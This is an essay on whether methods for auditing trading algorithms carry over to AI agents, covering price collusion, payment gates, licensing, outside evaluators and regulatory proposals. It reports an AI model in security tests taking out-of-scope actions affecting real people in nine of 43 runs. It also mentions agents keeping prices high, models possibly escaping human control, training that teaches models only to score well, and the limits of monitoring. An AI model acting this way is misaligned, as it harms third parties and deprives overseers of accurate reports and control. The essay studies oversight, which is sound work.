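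4. Limiting the inputs prevents the harm. It can stop hotels from learning one another's private plans through an agent. But general-purpose models have also read about price wars and how firms avoid them, and a 12-month age limit would not remove that knowledge because it doesn't go out of date. The sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment needed no private data from rivals to keep prices high. Using different models might make agents' decisions less alike, as simulations of herding may eventually show, but it would not ensure competition. A regulator should therefore forbid pooling private data and also examine the prices that follow, by running several copies of the agent together or applying the regret test where the hotels' records are good enough.

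## The conditions these methods relied on, and whether AI agents meet them

The British regulators who investigated Citigroup's accident had advantages that did not come from their methods. They knew that selling $1.4 billion of shares by mistake was harmful. Every order had a price and a size, and had to reach an exchange before it could do damage. Citigroup needed authorisation to trade, and the regulators had legal powers and specialist staff.

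Anyone who wants to apply this experience to AI agents has to assume that auditors of agents will have similar advantages. The argument has five premises:

1. Harm has a yardstick, such as a competitive price or an orderly market.
2. The software's actions are few and of fixed types, such as orders and prices.
3. Every action passes through a gate where someone can record or block it, such as an exchange or a broker.
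4. The firm holds a licence that it can lose.
5. The auditor has access by law, and enough staff to use it.

Few of the methods need all five conditions. A limit on the size of payments needs typed actions and a checkpoint that can block a payment before it goes through, while the regret test needs a benchmark but no checkpoint. Competition authorities have mostly worked without being able to threaten a firm's licence, since a shop doesn't need a licence to set prices.

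Trading is a natural precedent because software was making decisions with real money there long before today's AI agents existed. But *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, concludes that existing safeguards "have become obsolete" for AI trading. Breeden was more cautious in her June 2026 speech, saying that regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that authorities must keep asking whether they are sufficient.

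The controls that stopped most of Citigroup's orders would have worked the same way if a learning system had generated the orders, so calling the rules obsolete goes too far. The weaker part of the rules is the assumption that a firm can test a program and then know how it will behave.

### A yardstick for harm

An agent's auditor often has a definite standard, which is what the user or tester authorised. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an incident in its security tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*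 (2026).

The institute could count those runs because the test had a defined scope. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions was probably between about 11 and 35 per cent. An auditor could use a figure like this to compare one model with the next.

The most serious harms are much harder to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish benchmark scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to score well. Cotra therefore worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything precise to audit.

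Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) This claim is harder to check than whether a trading firm ever sent an order above €1 million, which an inspector can look up in a log. A year without a catastrophe does little to test the claim, because such a year is the normal outcome whether the annual risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

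Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a partial solution, in which evaluators would verify or falsify developers' safety claims. This should work best for narrow claims, such as a claim that a monitoring program covers every agent a company uses internally.

Financial regulators may be less able to rely on intent as trading software becomes more autonomous. Azzutti's *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology* distinguishes manipulation in which people use AI as a tool from "AI-dependent" manipulation, where human intent may be unclear. This is a problem for a regulator who has to establish the purpose of a cancelled order.

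### Actions of a few known types

Agents are closer to meeting this premise than they may seem, because they act through tools. A payment tool receives an amount and a payee, and a calendar tool receives a date and a time. A company that gives its agent only such tools can limit the agent's actions much as a broker limits orders.

An AI agent's most useful tools are also its most general. An agent with a web browser mostly clicks and types, and a click can open a news story, publish a file or accept a contract. The log records every click, but a rule that counts clicks can't distinguish accepting a contract from opening a news story.

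*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that financial firms already have a related problem, because the usual rules for managing models assume a stable algorithm that is validated once, while some trading agents learn continuously.

The proposed remedy is a set of control modules in four layers. In the first, small modules beside each model enforce limits within milliseconds. In the second, the firm runs modules that apply its policies to all its models. In the third, the regulator's own agents search anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion or instability. Independent auditors run the modules in the fourth.

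The regulator's agents would fill a gap, because no single firm can see a pattern spread across a market. The design is harder to transfer to agents that do office work. The paper's case study is about spoofing, which a module can look for in the sequence of orders and cancellations. A module that judges whether an e-mail is misleading would probably have to be a language model itself, with some of the same weaknesses as the model it checks.

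### A gate that every action passes through

Payment systems could control access for agents that shop. According to Breeden, the Bank of England is leading the design of Britain's next retail payments infrastructure and wants it to support payments by agents. She also warned that AI firms and payment systems are developing their own protocols, which could lead to several closed systems with different rules.

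Agents can do a lot of harm without paying anyone, and even a developer may not know which systems its agents have accessed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for tests in which its models had reached the internet by mistake. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff found these tests in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and among them found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

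An exchange never has to search for orders in this way. The episode is also a reason to have outside audits, since staff found the missing transcripts only because they were preparing material for an evaluator.

Agents therefore meet this condition for money, or soon could, but not for information. A bank can refuse a payment, but only the company that runs an agent is in a position to stop it from posting a confidential document on a public website.

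### A licence to lose

A trading firm without authorisation has to stop trading, so its managers have a strong reason to answer a supervisor's questions. Developers of general-purpose models generally need no licence in Europe or the United States. China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to licensing, because they require developers to register services that could influence public opinion.

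Developers do face penalties under European law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Azzutti finds that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, documentation and human oversight, are more detailed than MiFID II's main requirements for trading algorithms.

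The detailed requirements don't help much here, because neither trading programs nor shopping assistants are on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The threat of withdrawal is also hard to believe, since withdrawing a model would stop every product that runs on it.

Fines may be enough without a licensing requirement. The ACCC penalised Trivago and the European Commission penalised Google, though neither company needed a licence to rank hotels or search results. But both cases took years, and a developer may replace an agent's model several times before a court reaches a decision.

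### Who may audit an AI developer

At the end of 2026, most outside access to AI developers depends on their consent.

| Auditor | Authority | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so | Needs grounds, such as missing information or a suspected systemic risk |
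| California | Law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026 | Receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, and sue | No general right to test models |
| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Receive incident reports and assess large developers | Not yet in force |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | Test models, sometimes with safeguards off | Developers can refuse |
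| METR, Accenture and others | Agreements with developers | Work inside a company | The company chooses its evaluators |

The Commission has the strongest power, including the access to code and programming interfaces described earlier. A voluntary code of practice under the Act also commits its signatories to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with exceptions, for instance if a company can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

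California's law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to give an auditor access. New York is placing its new oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, so a financial regulator will soon be partly responsible for overseeing AI developers.

Some companies have voluntarily gone further. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies later pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said in the same October announcement that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic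 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and office space.

Funding for staff is also arriving. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity. It adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

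### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report without this level of access. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers could assess whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not run their own tests or discover an incident that Anthropic had left out.

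Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

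The review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the period it covered. A conclusion that depends on a model's limits may no longer hold once the company trains a better model, whereas a test of a trading algorithm remains useful until the algorithm or its market changes materially.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

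In November, with deeper access, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

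*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was slightly below 2, but it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher than 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Without an outside reader, the public would not have known how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speedup was.

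But the public still has to trust METR about evidence that the public cannot see. Financial supervisors keep secrets too, but they answer to legislatures and courts. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

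METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors who work inside some banks, but an AI company can make its evaluators leave, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

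*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines American legislation that would make some of this access compulsory. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

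There is a good technical argument for putting evaluators inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. An auditor who tests only the finished product will miss both. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become such an evaluator, but Knight Capital's failure supports its point about procedures. Apollo also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

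Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for the November plan. A leading company can pay for auditors and survive delays that might ruin a smaller rival, and a slower race may benefit whoever is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which responded to an earlier version of the plan, questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

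A leaked Anthropic draft bill gives the charge some support. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden much state law and was not clearly better than passing nothing. In November, however, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed on both state law and liability.

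A rule can be good even if it benefits Anthropic. Lawmakers can make such a rule less risky by deciding who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and who may redact their reports. If the government chose the evaluators and collected their fees from all developers, an evaluator could criticise a company without losing a client. Small firms would also avoid most of the cost if the requirements increased with a model's capabilities.

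### Muse and an agent that pays

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in Britain before the rules for it were in place. In its statement of 24 November, the CMA said that a supplier must present an agent in a way that matches how it works and tell customers about its risks and limitations, and that customers must be able to control it easily.

According to Breeden, consumers mostly still made the payment themselves in June. Suppose a personal agent can also pay, and a customer tells it to buy a washing machine for no more than £400 including delivery. It finds one for £389, overlooks a £35 delivery charge and pays £424.

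The standard is clear here because the agent overspent by £24. It would be less clear if the agent had paid £395 for a machine that another shop sold for £360. If the supplier had advertised the agent as finding the best deal, the CMA could ask whether the advertisement was misleading. If the supplier had promised only to save the customer time, the case would be weaker.

The payment is also a typed action, with an amount and a payee. But the agent may have also accepted the shop's terms and given the shop a home address, and a spending limit doesn't cover either of those actions.

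The customer's bank is a gate, but it receives only a request to pay £424, without the £400 limit, so it has no reason to block the payment. To enforce the limit, the bank would need to receive it with the payment, in a form that the agent cannot alter. Breeden lists consent for multiple transactions, dispute resolution and liability for mistaken payments among the biggest unresolved issues.

Meta didn't need a licence from the CMA, but it told the CMA about its plans several weeks before the launch and made its terms fairer after the two had talked. The threat of a penalty may have helped, because since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The UK Treasury plans to consult on how the rules for payment services should adapt to agents.

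Access is the weakest part. The CMA has promised to review closely how Muse works in practice, but it can't order Meta to run a test in a consumer case. It shares the work with the regulators for data protection, financial services and communications, and the four wrote to ministers about personal agents on 16 November. They have also set up a form for users to report problems.

A customer who pays £424 may well fill in that form, but one who pays £395 for a £360 machine probably won't, because nothing appears to have gone wrong. To find such cases, officials would have to use the agent as customers do, giving it a few hundred shopping tasks, and compare what it buys with what was on sale.
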